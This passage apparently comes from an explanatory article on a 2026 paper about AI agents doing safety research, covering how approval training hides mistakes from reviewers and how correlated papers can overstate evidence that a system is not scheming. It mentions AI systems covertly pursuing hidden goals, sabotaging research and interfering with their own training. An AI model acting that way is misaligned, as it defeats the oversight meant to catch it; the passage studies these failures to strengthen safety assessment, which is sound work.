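### Errors that survive review

Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which considers a case where these problems could do great damage. In this case, AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Their research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new system is not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the work.

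One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 80 of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 20 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 74 of them. If training then removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 8 of the first kind and 18 of the second remain. The model now makes 26 mistakes instead of 100, but reviewers catch only 9 of them, or 35% instead of 74%.

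If the reviewers are alike, a second reviewer will miss most of the same mistakes. The reviewers' catch rate before training would also be a poor guide to their catch rate afterwards, a problem Irving identified with ordinary questions and debate questions. This example assumes that training works only through what reviewers notice, but a model might also improve in ways that remove mistakes the reviewers miss.

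Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no human researcher would, and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but here the first sign of a mistake might be that a dangerous system is already in use.

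### Ten papers that share an assumption

The paper's other main argument is about how to combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the new system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the system is very unlikely to be scheming. But if they all rely on the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave, they can all be misleading.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a system is equally likely to be scheming or not, and each paper reports a reassuring result with probability 0.9 if it is not scheming and 0.3 if it is. Ten reassuring papers then give odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, against scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case each paper is reassuring with probability 0.9 whether or not the system is scheming. The odds fall to about 10 to 1, and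 further papers based on the same theory would hardly change them. Dietrich and List's unanimous jury reached a similar limit, because its members all saw the same evidence.

Papers also overlap because the agents that write them have the same weights and training, and the human reviewers share biases. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs may miss the dependence. The pattern can also change suddenly, because if a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do this fails at once. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but a person or an agent has to choose them well.

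Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods don't handle a human answerer who is systematically wrong. They say that current methods assume a person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Most of the methods do assume this, although Irving's rejection rule and the work on robust computations allow for some wrong answers. The methods also combine answers in a way that doesn't suit safety assessments. A debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a logical argument, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors overlap in unknown ways.

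They still expect splitting a question to help if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that holds for this kind of research. They suggest testing this on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, with the experts' answers as the key. Another test would use finished research projects whose results are newer than the model's training data.
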